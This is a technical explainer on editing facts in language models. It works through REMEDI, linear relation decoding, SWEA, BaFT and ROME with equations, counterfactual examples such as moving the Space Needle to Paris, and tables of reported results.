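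Answers of several tokens need more than one edit. A final state determines only the next token, and the model computes a new one after each token that it writes. The probability of an answer $y$ with $n$ tokens is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

and each term depends on a different final state. Suppose that the new fact puts the Space Needle in New Orleans. An edit at "of" can raise "New", but at the next position the unedited model may well prefer "York". That position needs its own edit, with a vector that favours "Orleans". Keeping the old vector switched on would only raise "New" again. For some names, such as Buenos Aires, the model will probably finish the answer unaided because hardly anything else follows the first word.

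Sinii and colleagues found that appending "Step" to the prompt gave better maths answers than the trained last-layer vector in Llama3.1-8B-It, when the model always chose the most probable next word. They suggest that the vector also disturbed later steps, because the same vector was applied at every position. A final-state edit for a longer answer therefore needs a trigger that also tracks how much of the answer the model has already written.

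A more basic limit is that no earlier computation can use the new fact. Consider "The currency used in the city of the Space Needle is the". To answer "euro", the model has to connect the tower to Paris and then Paris to its currency. By the time a final-state edit takes effect, the model has already completed these steps using Seattle, and its final state favours "dollar". Adding a vector that makes "Paris" more likely doesn't help, because the prompt asks for a currency.

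SAKE can get around this only if the engineer prepares the consequences in advance. If the training set includes the currency prompt, the target state comes from a run in which the instruction already gives the answer. Since $m(h)$ depends on $h$, one map can then send city prompts towards "Paris" and currency prompts towards "euro", which a fixed vector can't do. The model still doesn't infer the currency from the new location, and the edit reaches an unlisted consequence only if the map happens to generalize to it. Scialanga and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their prompts capture everything that follows from an edit. They also say that their method can't easily include reversed questions, which start from the city and ask for the tower.

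So the order of the questions matters. If the model has written that the Space Needle is in Paris, it may answer "euro" when asked about the currency. If the currency question comes first, the vector at "le" still encodes a tower in Seattle.

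## Adding a learned vector at the subject tokens

An engineer can make later computation use the new fact by changing the vector at "le" itself, in an early or middle layer. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) introduced one such method, REMEDI (short for "representation mediation"). It edits the hidden state at one token in one layer and does not change the model's weights.

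### How REMEDI computes the vector

REMEDI replaces the state at the last subject token, $h_{\text{entity}}$, with

$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

The vector $h_{\text{attr}}$ encodes the new attribute. To get it for the Space Needle, the engineer runs the unedited model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of Paris" and averages the hidden states of the words after the name. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from training and are the same for every fact in a dataset. Together they turn the attribute encoding into the subject vector

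$$d = W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

When the model later processes a prompt about the Space Needle, the engineer adds $d$ at "le" in the chosen layer, and the remaining layers run as usual.

SAKE fits a new map for each fact, using a hundred or more prompts. REMEDI trains its editor once, and each further fact takes one run of the model and one matrix product. The training needs thousands of examples, though, each with a prompt, a subject, an attribute and a target word. For CounterFact, Hernandez and colleagues used 5,000 facts for training and 5,000 for testing. The trained editor also worked on new attributes. GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one after 99.5% of edits whose attribute had appeared in training, and after 95.5% of edits whose attribute had not.

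### The three training losses

REMEDI trains $W$ and $b$ through the language model, whose own weights stay fixed, using a loss based on how the edited state changes the output. It would be simpler to train a classifier to detect "is in Paris" in subject states and add the direction it finds, but a classifier can pick up information that is present in a state and has no influence on what the model writes.

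Let $x$ be a prompt about the subject, $o^*$ the new answer and $o^c$ the old one. The first loss raises the probability of the new answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}} = -\log P(o^* \mid x, z)$$

The second lowers the probability of the old answer, which matters when the model strongly associates the subject with it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \log P(o^c \mid x, z)$$

With these two losses alone, the editor could learn to make "Paris" likely at every position after "Space Needle". A third loss prevents this by comparing the edited and unedited models on the words between the name and the answer:

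$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<i}, z)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. In the running example, it penalises an edit that stops the model from expecting "of" after "The Space Needle is in the city". The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

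with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$ for CounterFact. None of the three losses includes a different question about the same subject, such as the year in which the Space Needle opened.

Hernandez and colleagues trained an editor for every layer of GPT-J and kept the best one for each task. The best editor was at layer 1 for CounterFact and at layer 12 for a task about people's occupations.

### Replacing a sentence with a vector

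The occupation task tests whether a subject vector can replace a sentence in the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues took one sentence from each of several thousand short biographies, skipping the opening sentence because it often states the occupation, and shortened the person's name to a first name. The model then completed a prompt such as "Anita has the occupation of", and its answer counted as correct if it ranked the true occupation first among 28.

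GPT-J's output often didn't reflect the sentence. After a sentence about Anita's legal office, it described her as a Licensed Practical Nurse who had practised law for over 30 years. To apply REMEDI, Hernandez and colleagues computed $h_{\text{attr}}$ from the same sentence. They trained the editor on 5,000 people, using prompts that contained only the name, and tested it on 5,000 others. They left out $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ because a first name alone gives the model no earlier occupation to suppress.

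| Model | Sentence in the prompt (%) | Sentence and vector (%) | Name only (%) | Name and vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 7.9 | 8.4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-J | 55 | 71 | 5 | 66 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 71 | 72 | 4 | 64 |

In GPT-J, the vector without the sentence (66%) gave better answers than the sentence without the vector (55%). This comparison favours REMEDI, because the editor was trained on 5,000 correct answers, while the unedited model was given none. $W$ can learn which details go with which occupation, and $b$ can favour occupations that are common in the data. Llama 2 uses the sentence better on its own, and adding the vector gained only one point. Hernandez and colleagues note that a model like GPT-4 mostly handles such prompts without help. The more robust result, in the last two columns, is that a single vector added at a name had a large effect on an answer several words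 later in all three models.

The vector may not resemble the model's own encoding of the fact. If it did, the vector for a true attribute should line up with the subject's unedited state whenever the model knows the fact. Hernandez and colleagues used this idea to predict GPT-J's errors on CounterFact prompts, expecting an error if the subject's state lined up better with a false attribute than with the true one. The correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.26, compared with 0.93 for a classifier trained directly on the model's errors. The CounterFact vectors were also much longer than the states they were added to, so they may work partly by shrinking the subject's original state when later layers normalise the sum.

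### Why the edit survives rewording

Word order is part of the explanation. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle can be found in" are the same up to the token "le", so the state there is identical in both prompts, before and after the edit. If other words come first, as in "To go up the Space Needle", the state before the edit differs somewhat, but the engineer still adds the same $d$.

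The rest depends on how the later layers use the state. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied this step. Let $s$ be the subject's state in a middle layer and $o$ the final state from which the model predicts the object. For a fixed relation $r$, they proposed the approximation

$$o \approx W_r s + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ belongs to the relation and has nothing to do with REMEDI's $W$. Adding $d$ to the subject's state then gives

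$$W_r(s+d) + b_r = (W_r s + b_r) + W_r d$$

so the final state moves by $W_r d$. With $g = u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Seattle}}$ as before, and ignoring the final normalisation, Paris gains $g \cdot W_r d$ on Seattle.

For a fixed vector $d$ added to the final state, the gain was $g \cdot d$ on every prompt. When the vector is added at the subject tokens, the gain also depends on the relation's matrix, $W_r$. Two wordings that both ask for the city should have nearly the same $W_r$, so the gain for Paris should be about the same on both. A question about the opening year has a different $W_r$, so the same $d$ can have a different effect there.

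To estimate $W_r$, Hernandez and colleagues took the derivative of $o$ with respect to $s$ for eight example subjects and averaged the results. The averaged matrix underestimated how much $o$ changes from one subject to another, so they multiplied it by 2.25 for GPT-J. They then checked whether the approximation predicted the same first token as the full model for new subjects. They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model already answered correctly.

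They call the approximation robust for 48% of the relations, roughly those for which it reproduced more than 60% of the model's answers. Its success hardly depended on the prompt's wording. For capital cities, agreement was 84 to 87% across four prompts, including a question. But they estimated a new matrix for each prompt, so this doesn't prove that the matrices were the same. Another check supports the account a little more directly. Matrices estimated from prompts with several worked examples performed about as well on subject states from prompts containing only the subject's name.

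### Running the approximation backwards

If the approximation holds, it also gives a recipe for an edit. To move the final state from $o$ to $o'$, one has to change the subject's state by

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

The target $o'$ can come from another subject that already has the desired answer. For the Space Needle, it could be the final state for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. An exact inverse of $W_r$ works badly in practice because $W_r$ shrinks many directions almost to nothing, and its inverse would magnify any noise in them. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted only the strongest directions, between 17 and 243 depending on the relation.

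In one test, they changed Miles Davis's instrument from the trumpet to the guitar. They took $o'$ from a prompt about Cat Stevens, added $\Delta s$ to the state for Miles Davis and ran the remaining layers of GPT-J. The model now completed "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". An edit counted as successful if the first token of the new answer became the model's top prediction, which is a stricter test than CounterFact's. On average over the relations, 81% of the edits succeeded, although the approximation itself reproduced only 59% of the model's answers. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

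| Relation | Approximation agrees with the model (%) | Inverse edit succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 88 | 99 |
| Sport of a professional athlete | 76 | 94 |
| Continent of a landmark | 56 | 91 |
| Country of a landmark | 36 | 68 |
| Headquarters of a company | 21 | 49 |
| CEO of a company | 6 | 31 |

These success rates somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of directions separately for each relation to maximize the number of successful edits. They also left the factor of 2.25 out of the inverse, so each edit was 2.25 times as long as their corrected approximation implies.

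The linear account fits the Space Needle example rather poorly. The closest relation in the table is a landmark's country, for which the linear approximation missed almost two thirds of the model's answers. REMEDI doesn't depend on the account being true, because it trains its vectors through the full non-linear model. The account is best seen as a simplified explanation of why rewording does little harm, and it holds well for some relations and badly for others.

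### One vector, two relations

The linear account also predicts that an edit meant to change the Space Needle's city can change the answers to other questions about the building, because the model uses the same vector at "le" for all of them.

Suppose, for example, that the subject's state has only two dimensions. The later layers read the location along the direction $(1, 0)$, so an edit $d$ moves the comparison between the cities by $(1,0) \cdot d$ towards Paris. They read the opening year along $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the same edit moves the comparison between the true year, 1962, and a wrong one, say 1972, by $(0.6, 0.8) \cdot d$ towards 1972. In the notation above, each direction is $W_r^{\top} g$ for its own relation and pair of answers.

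As before, Seattle leads by 3 logits and the engineer wants Paris to lead by 2, which takes a shift of 5. Two edits that achieve this are:

| Edit | Shift towards Paris | Shift towards 1972 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(5,\ 0)$ | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| $(5,\ -3.75)$ | 5 | 0 | 6.25 |

The edit $(5, 0)$ is the shortest that moves the location by 5, but it also moves the year by $0.6 \times 5 = 3$. If 1962 led by only 2 logits, the model would give the wrong year. The edit $(5, -3.75)$ cancels this shift, since $0.6 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 3.75 = 0$, but its length is $\sqrt{5^2 + 3.75^2} = 6.25$ instead of 5.

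How much longer the edit has to be depends on how similar the two directions are. If both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is $c$, the shortest edit that moves the location by 5 and leaves the year alone has length

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

This is 6.25 for $c = 0.6$, about 11.5 for $c = 0.9$ and about 35 for $c = 0.99$. If the directions are the same, no edit can change one answer and leave the other unchanged.

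The extra component can also make the edit less reliable on rewordings. Suppose that for the prompt "To go up the Space Needle, tourists first travel to", Seattle leads by 3.5 and the model reads the location along $(0.9, 0.3)$. The edit $(5, 0)$ shifts the result toward Paris by 4.5, which is enough to change the answer. The edit $(5, -3.75)$ shifts it by only 3.375, so Seattle stays narrowly ahead. The component that protects the year therefore makes the edit fail on this rewording, unless the engineer makes the edit stronger still.

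Neither method looks for the second kind of edit. The inverse edit uses only $W_r$ for the relation it changes, so it favours short edits such as $(5, 0)$. REMEDI's losses don't account for other relations either. A real editor would have to protect many relations, each with many possible answers, so it would need far more than one correction.

Some changes to related facts are desirable, because an edit that changes a subject's city should also change its country. In another REMEDI experiment, Hernandez and colleagues added features to everyday concepts, such as being made of metal to an olive. Features that people associate with the added one, such as being shiny, became 7.1 percentage points more probable on average. When they put the new feature in the prompt instead, the increase was only 0.4 points. But the edit can also change associated facts that should stay the same. After REMEDI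 changed the field of the mathematician Leonhard Euler to opera, GPT-J also wrote that he was born in Venice.

### Deciding when to add the vector

A subject vector affects only the prompts it is added to. In the REMEDI experiments, the dataset marks the subject in each prompt, and the researchers decide which prompts to edit. They never add the vector to prompts about a neighbour such as Pike Place Market, so REMEDI has a perfect neighbourhood score on CounterFact.

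*SWEA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds the subject by matching token numbers exactly, instead of relying on a person. SWEA (Subject Word Embedding Altering) adds its vectors to the input embeddings of the subject's tokens, before the first layer. "San Francisco", for example, consists of tokens 2986 and 6033, so SWEA stores its vectors under the key "2986_6033". It searches each input for stored keys and adds the vectors where it finds one. If several keys match, the published algorithm alters only the one stretch of text that matches the longest key.

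Unlike REMEDI, SWEA optimises the vectors separately for each fact, in 25 steps, and needs no training set. It optimises them to raise the probability of the new answer when the prompt follows various model-written opening phrases, so that the vectors don't depend on one context. It then estimates which entries of the subject's embedding contribute most to the old answer and subtracts half of their original value.

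Li and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact edits at once. Efficacy was 99.6% and generalisation 98.3% in GPT-J, compared with 98.4% and 93.5% in Llama 2 (7B). Specificity fell from 83.5% to 79.0% in GPT-J and from 82.4% to 79.3% in Llama 2. Exact matching should leave other subjects unaffected, so this drop probably comes from neighbourhood prompts about subjects that were also among the 10,000. On zsRE, accuracy on the unrelated questions did not change. But Llama 2 gave the new answer to only 50.7% of the zsRE questions used for the edits, so vectors added at the input don't always override what the model has learned.

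An exact match fails when a text refers to the subject by another name, such as "Seattle's famous observation tower" for the Space Needle. Li and colleagues considered only subjects with a single name and suggest adding a list of aliases. Since SWEA stores one vector per token, an alias with a different number of tokens would also need its own vectors. The opposite error occurs when two subjects share a name. There is a London Bridge in London and another in Lake Havasu City, Arizona, and a string match would apply an edit meant for one to both.

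Li and colleagues do not discuss pronouns, for which the effect of the edit is less clear. In "The Space Needle opened in 1962. It is in the city of", the edit is applied at the matched name in the first sentence. The last position can still attend to that name, so the edit may work even though the second sentence contains only "It". If the name appears nowhere in the text, the edit has no effect.

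A person can recognise aliases and pronouns and add a REMEDI vector at whichever word refers to the tower, but doing this by hand doesn't scale to thousands of facts. The edit can also fail if the person adds the vector only at "It", because the name in the first sentence still encodes a tower in Seattle and later positions can take the old answer from there. The REMEDI editor was trained on names, so it may also work less well on a pronoun.

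### Does a linear edit force a trade-off?

An edit with a built-in trigger wouldn't need a person or a list of names. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* that a linear edit can't provide such a trigger. Their experiments edit the last few positions of the prompt and the answer instead of the subject tokens, but the argument applies to hidden states anywhere.

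They start from an existing method called ReFT (representation fine-tuning), which changes a state $h$ to

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Ah + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are a few perpendicular unit vectors. ReFT replaces the part of $h$ along these directions with a learned linear function, $Ah + b$, and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. If $A = R$, this just adds the fixed vector $R^{\top}b$ to $h$, so adding a subject vector for one fact is a special case of ReFT.

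The argument assumes that changes to a state $h$ within some radius $\varepsilon(h)$ don't alter the knowledge it carries. The edit has to move the old state $h_0$ to a target state $t$ that carries the new fact. To generalise, it must also move every state within $\varepsilon(h_0)$ of $h_0$ to within $\varepsilon(t)$ of $t$. This limits how quickly the edit can vary from one state to the next, and because the edit is linear, the same limit applies everywhere. An unrelated state close to $h_0$ must therefore move almost as far as $h_0$ does.

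Suppose $\varepsilon(h_0) = \varepsilon(t) = 1$ and $t$ is 8 units from $h_0$. An unrelated state also has a radius of 1 and is 2 units from $h_0$, so its region just touches the region around $h_0$. Under Liu and colleagues' bound, the shift can weaken by at most $\varepsilon(t)/\varepsilon(h_0) + 1 = 2$ units for each unit of distance from $h_0$. The unrelated state therefore moves at least $8 - 2 \times 2 = 4$ units, which takes it far outside its radius, and the edit damages the information that state encodes.

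The theorem describes what happens if such an unrelated state exists, but doesn't show that one exists for a given fact. It also covers only states to which the edit applies, so using a string match to restrict where a linear edit applies can still protect neighbours.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to make the strength of the edit depend on the state. Their method, BaFT (basis-level representation fine-tuning), gives each direction $r_k$ a weight $w_k(h)$ between 0 and 1:

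$$\Phi(h) = h + \sum_k w_k(h)\, r_k\left(a_k^{\top}h + b_k - r_k^{\top}h\right)$$

If all weights are 1, the method is the same as ReFT. The weights control how strongly the edit applies to each state, so the edit almost disappears for an unrelated state if its weights are close to 0. When examples of unrelated knowledge are available, an additional loss trains the weights to be small on them.

For single edits, which did not use this additional loss, the benefit was small. Liu and colleagues measured locality as how far the model kept its original output on unrelated prompts. On three datasets with Llama 2 (7B, chat version), BaFT raised it from 0.71 to 0.73, from 0.78 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94, with no loss of efficacy. The gap was much wider after 1,000 zsRE edits made one after another:

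| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | ReFT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | BaFT | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | ReFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | BaFT | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 1.1 (7B) | ReFT | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 1.1 (7B) | BaFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

Most of this improvement seems to come from the examples of unrelated knowledge. In a run with 100 edits on Llama 2, the weights alone raised locality from 0.84 to 0.86. Adding the locality loss raised it to 0.98 but lowered efficacy from 0.77 to 0.73 and generalisation from 0.71 to 0.67, so the trade-off became smaller but remained. The locality scores come from zsRE, whose unrelated questions are a weak test.

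State-dependent weights would help less at the subject tokens than at the last position. At the last position, the state reflects the whole question, so the weights can in principle distinguish a question about the city from one about the year. In "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle opened to visitors in the year", the state at "le" is the same because the prompts differ only after that token. Any function of that state therefore makes the same change in both prompts. An edit at "le" can change the city without changing the year only if the later layers read the two relations along different directions.

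## Rewriting one MLP layer with a rank-one update

ROME changes a single matrix, $W_{proj}$ in a middle layer, so that the MLP returns a new vector at the subject token, the "le" of "Space Needle". This requires no added code to look for the subject's name. Meng and colleagues first choose a key that represents the subject and search for a value that makes the model write "Paris". They then solve for the change that makes the matrix map the key to the value while altering its other outputs as little as possible. Below, $W$ is $W_{proj}$ before the edit and $\hat W$ is the matrix after it.

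### The matrix as a store of keys and values

Suppose that the layer has learned many pairs of keys and values. Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be the keys and the columns of $V$ the matching values. A perfect memory would satisfy $WK = V$, but no matrix can do this for an arbitrary list with more pairs than a key has entries (6,400 in GPT-2 XL). Meng and colleagues assume that training found the best compromise, the matrix with the smallest total squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

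$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

This is a strong assumption, since training adjusts $W$ to predict text and nobody has the list of pairs. But the derivation ultimately needs only $KK^{\top}$, which one can estimate from ordinary text.

### Finding the key and the value

The key for the Space Needle is the long vector that enters $W$ at "le". It depends on the words before the name, so ROME averages it over $N$ random prefixes $x_j$, which the model generates itself:

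$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The main text of the paper gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but the appendix gives 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Without prefixes, the combined CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL was 86.1 instead of 89.2, while tripling the number of prefixes made no difference. Because $k_*$ is an average, almost all prompts, including the one used for the edit, do not match it exactly.

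ROME then looks for the value $v_*$ that $W$ should return for this key, and it does so without changing any weights. It runs the model on the original prompt $p$, replaces the MLP's output at "le" with a trial vector $z$, and lets the later layers continue from there. Gradient descent adjusts $z$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

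where $P_z$ is the model with the replaced output. The first term makes "Paris" more probable after the prompt, again with random text in front of it. The second is a penalty on drift. Its prompt $p'$ is "The Space Needle is a", and it keeps the model's predictions there close to what they were, so that the edited Space Needle is still a tower. On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues do this at layer 18, where their sweep over tokens and layers found the best generalisation. The search takes at most 20 steps, and the whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

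Up to this point, ROME is a subject-token edit. The difference

$$d = v_* - Wk_*$$

is a subject vector, and an engineer could add it to the MLP's output at "le" whenever a string match finds "Space Needle". ROME's last step stores $d$ in the matrix together with a trigger, which is the match between the current key and $k_*$.

The penalty on drift gives ROME's vector some protection that REMEDI's losses don't provide, but it covers only one other question about the subject, not the opening year. It can also fail to prevent the drift it targets. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

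### The closed-form update

The new matrix should still fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it has to return $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly. In other words, $\hat W$ should minimise $\lVert \hat WK - V \rVert^2$ subject to $\hat Wk_* = v_*$. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

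Subtracting the earlier equation for $W$ removes $V$. Writing $C = KK^{\top}$, this leaves

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

and, since $C$ is symmetric and assumed to be invertible,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

To find $\Lambda$, multiply both sides by $k_*$ and use the constraint:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k_*} = \frac{d}{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k_*}$$

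This is a rank-one update. It can change all of the roughly ten million entries of the matrix in GPT-2 XL, but 8,000 numbers are enough to describe it.

Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys that the model produces on Wikipedia articles. Multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the update, because the constant cancels between $\Lambda$ and the row vector. An average over a sample therefore works as well as the sum over all stored keys. The sample includes keys from every kind of token, not just names.

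### How much of the edit another subject receives

For any other key $k'$, the edited matrix returns

$$\hat Wk' = Wk' + s(k')\,d, \qquad s(k') = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k'}{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k_*}$$

The share $s(k')$ is 1 for the stored key and 0 for a key at right angles to $C^{-1}k_*$. It has no threshold below which the edit switches off. The share also grows with the length of $k'$, and when it is negative, the edit pushes the subject away from Paris.

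A case with two dimensions shows what $C$ contributes. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, $W$ returns $(1, 1)$ for this key, so $d = (2, 0)$. The row vector is $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is 1.25. This gives $\Lambda = (2, 0)/1.25 = (1.6, 0)$ and the update

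$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix returns $(3, 1)$ for $k_*$, as it should. A neighbour with the key $(1, 0.2)$ receives $(0.25 + 0.2)/1.25 = 36\%$ of the change. If $C$ were the identity matrix, it would receive $(1 + 0.2)/2 = 60\%$. Here are the shares for a few keys:

| Key | Share with $C = \text{diag}(4, 1)$ | Share with the identity |
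|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$, the edited subject | 100% | 100% |
| $(1, 0.2)$, a neighbour | 36% | 60% |
| $(0.2, 1)$, another neighbour | 84% | 60% |
| $(1, 0.7)$, the edited subject after an unusual opening | 76% | 85% |

The matrix $C$ reflects that the first entry tends to be large in keys of all kinds, so a match there is weak evidence about the subject. ROME therefore gives that entry less weight, which reduces the edit's effect on the neighbour that resembles the Space Needle mainly in the first entry. However, the edit affects the neighbour that resembles it in the second, more distinctive entry more than it would if $C$ were the identity.

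Using $C$ keeps the share small on average. Let $r$ be the row vector scaled so that $r \cdot k_* = 1$. The share is then $s(k') = r \cdot k'$. If $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over the corpus, the mean squared share is $rCr^{\top}$, and ROME's choice of $r$ makes this as small as possible. In the example it is 0.8, compared with 1.25 when the identity replaces $C$ in choosing $r$. But most tokens in Wikipedia have nothing to do with landmarks, and the formula doesn't specifically limit the share for Pike Place Market.

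Whether a neighbour's answer changes also depends on the later layers. Suppose the full $d$ shifts the logit difference between Paris and Seattle by 10 in favour of Paris, and a fraction of $d$ has a proportional effect. If Seattle leads by 4 logits for Pike Place Market, 36% of $d$ leaves Seattle ahead, but 60% changes the answer to Paris. This is only a rough guide because the real layers are not linear.

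### CounterFact results and the contrast with fine-tuning

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J, one edit at a time. They compared it with two kinds of fine-tuning that also change only $W_{proj}$ in one layer. One of them caps how far each weight can move.

| Model | Edit | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
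| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Capped fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Capped fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME lowers specificity by 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J. These figures count only the neighbours whose preferred answer changed. On GPT-J, the true answer's average lead on neighbourhood prompts also shrank from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points, so more neighbours moved towards the new object than the score counts.

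The gradient helps to explain why ordinary fine-tuning does so much worse on neighbours. For a prompt whose tokens have keys $k_1, \dots, k_T$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i k_i^{\top}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at the MLP's output for token $i$. A plain gradient step therefore adds one rank-one update for every token in the prompt. The update at "le" resembles ROME's with the identity in place of $C$. The updates at "city" and "of" have triggers too, and the prompt about Pike Place Market probably produces very similar keys at those words. ROME writes only at the subject's last token and so avoids this. The match with the experiment is loose, because the optimiser rescales the gradient and because fine-tuning worked on different layers (layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J), which Meng and colleagues chose by a search.

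Capping the change protects the neighbours, but the model still gives the old answer to more than half of the rewordings. One test edit makes the physicist Pierre Curie work in medicine. GPT-2 XL with capped fine-tuning still completed "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" with the discovery of radium. With ROME, it credited him with the first vaccine and, as before the edit, described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts for 50 edits were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's more consistent with the new fact, but they found them somewhat less fluent. CounterFact's fluency score barely reflected this difference in fluency.

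### An unusually strong signal

A fact inserted by ROME looks different inside the model from one learned in training. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, compared the two in GPT-2 XL. The unedited model gave the true object an average probability of 4.5%, and the edited model gave the new object 87%. They also used the logit lens to measure how much each layer's components added to the answer's score. At the edited layer, the MLP's contribution rose from 0.13 to 4.55. In later layers, attention contributed much more than usual, while the MLPs behaved broadly as before. Llama 3.2 3B showed a smaller jump at the edited layer and a sharp rise in attention's contribution at layers 19 to 21.

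Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits succeed through excess attention to the edited subject, which outweighs the old fact without erasing it. Their measurements also fit a simpler explanation of the attention result. Attention copies information from "le" to the last position, so if the vector at "le" contains far more of "Paris", the same attention weights will copy more of "Paris". Separate work they cite did find higher attention scores on edited subjects, so both effects may be present.

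Their main experiment tests whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained one mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits, each with its own edited copy of the matrix. The mask sets the same entries to zero in every copy. They trained it to make the original object more probable than the new one, remove few entries and keep the model's other predictions close to the original. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits not used in training.

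| Model | Entries removed (%) | Unseen ROME edits reversed (%) | Same top word as before the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |

When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The mask contains no information about the new edits, so they must rely on many of the same entries as the training edits. But both sets of edits came from the same ten relations, so the results don't show that one mask would work for every kind of fact.

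It is less surprising that the old answers came back, since ROME does not change the other layers that help produce "Seattle". Once the mask weakens the new signal, their contributions can determine the answer again.

### When the question takes another form

Rewordings that begin with "The Space Needle" produce the same key at "le", so the edit affects them equally at that token. A prompt such as "Answer briefly. Where is the Space Needle?" puts other words before the subject, which changes the key.

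*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for several simultaneous edits to one subject, such as a new chief executive and new headquarters for the same company. It uses methods derived from MEMIT, which spreads updates like ROME's over several layers. All the new facts share a key, so a single value has to produce the right answer to every question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often gave the edited facts correctly in the form used for the edit but not in reply to an instruction.

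The keys themselves hardly moved. Keys from statements, questions and instructions about the same fact had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92. To see why the answers still changed, Liu and colleagues compared two lengths. The tolerance is how much random noise one can add to the value before accuracy on the edited statement drops below a threshold such as 90%. The deviation is how far the edit's contribution moves when the form of the prompt changes the key from $k$ to $\tilde k$:

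$$D = \lVert (\hat W - W)(\tilde k - k) \rVert$$

The average tolerance was 92.9 for single edits but only 23.3 for joint edits to one subject. The average deviation was 26.1, just above the tolerance for joint edits. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the average deviation to 17.4.

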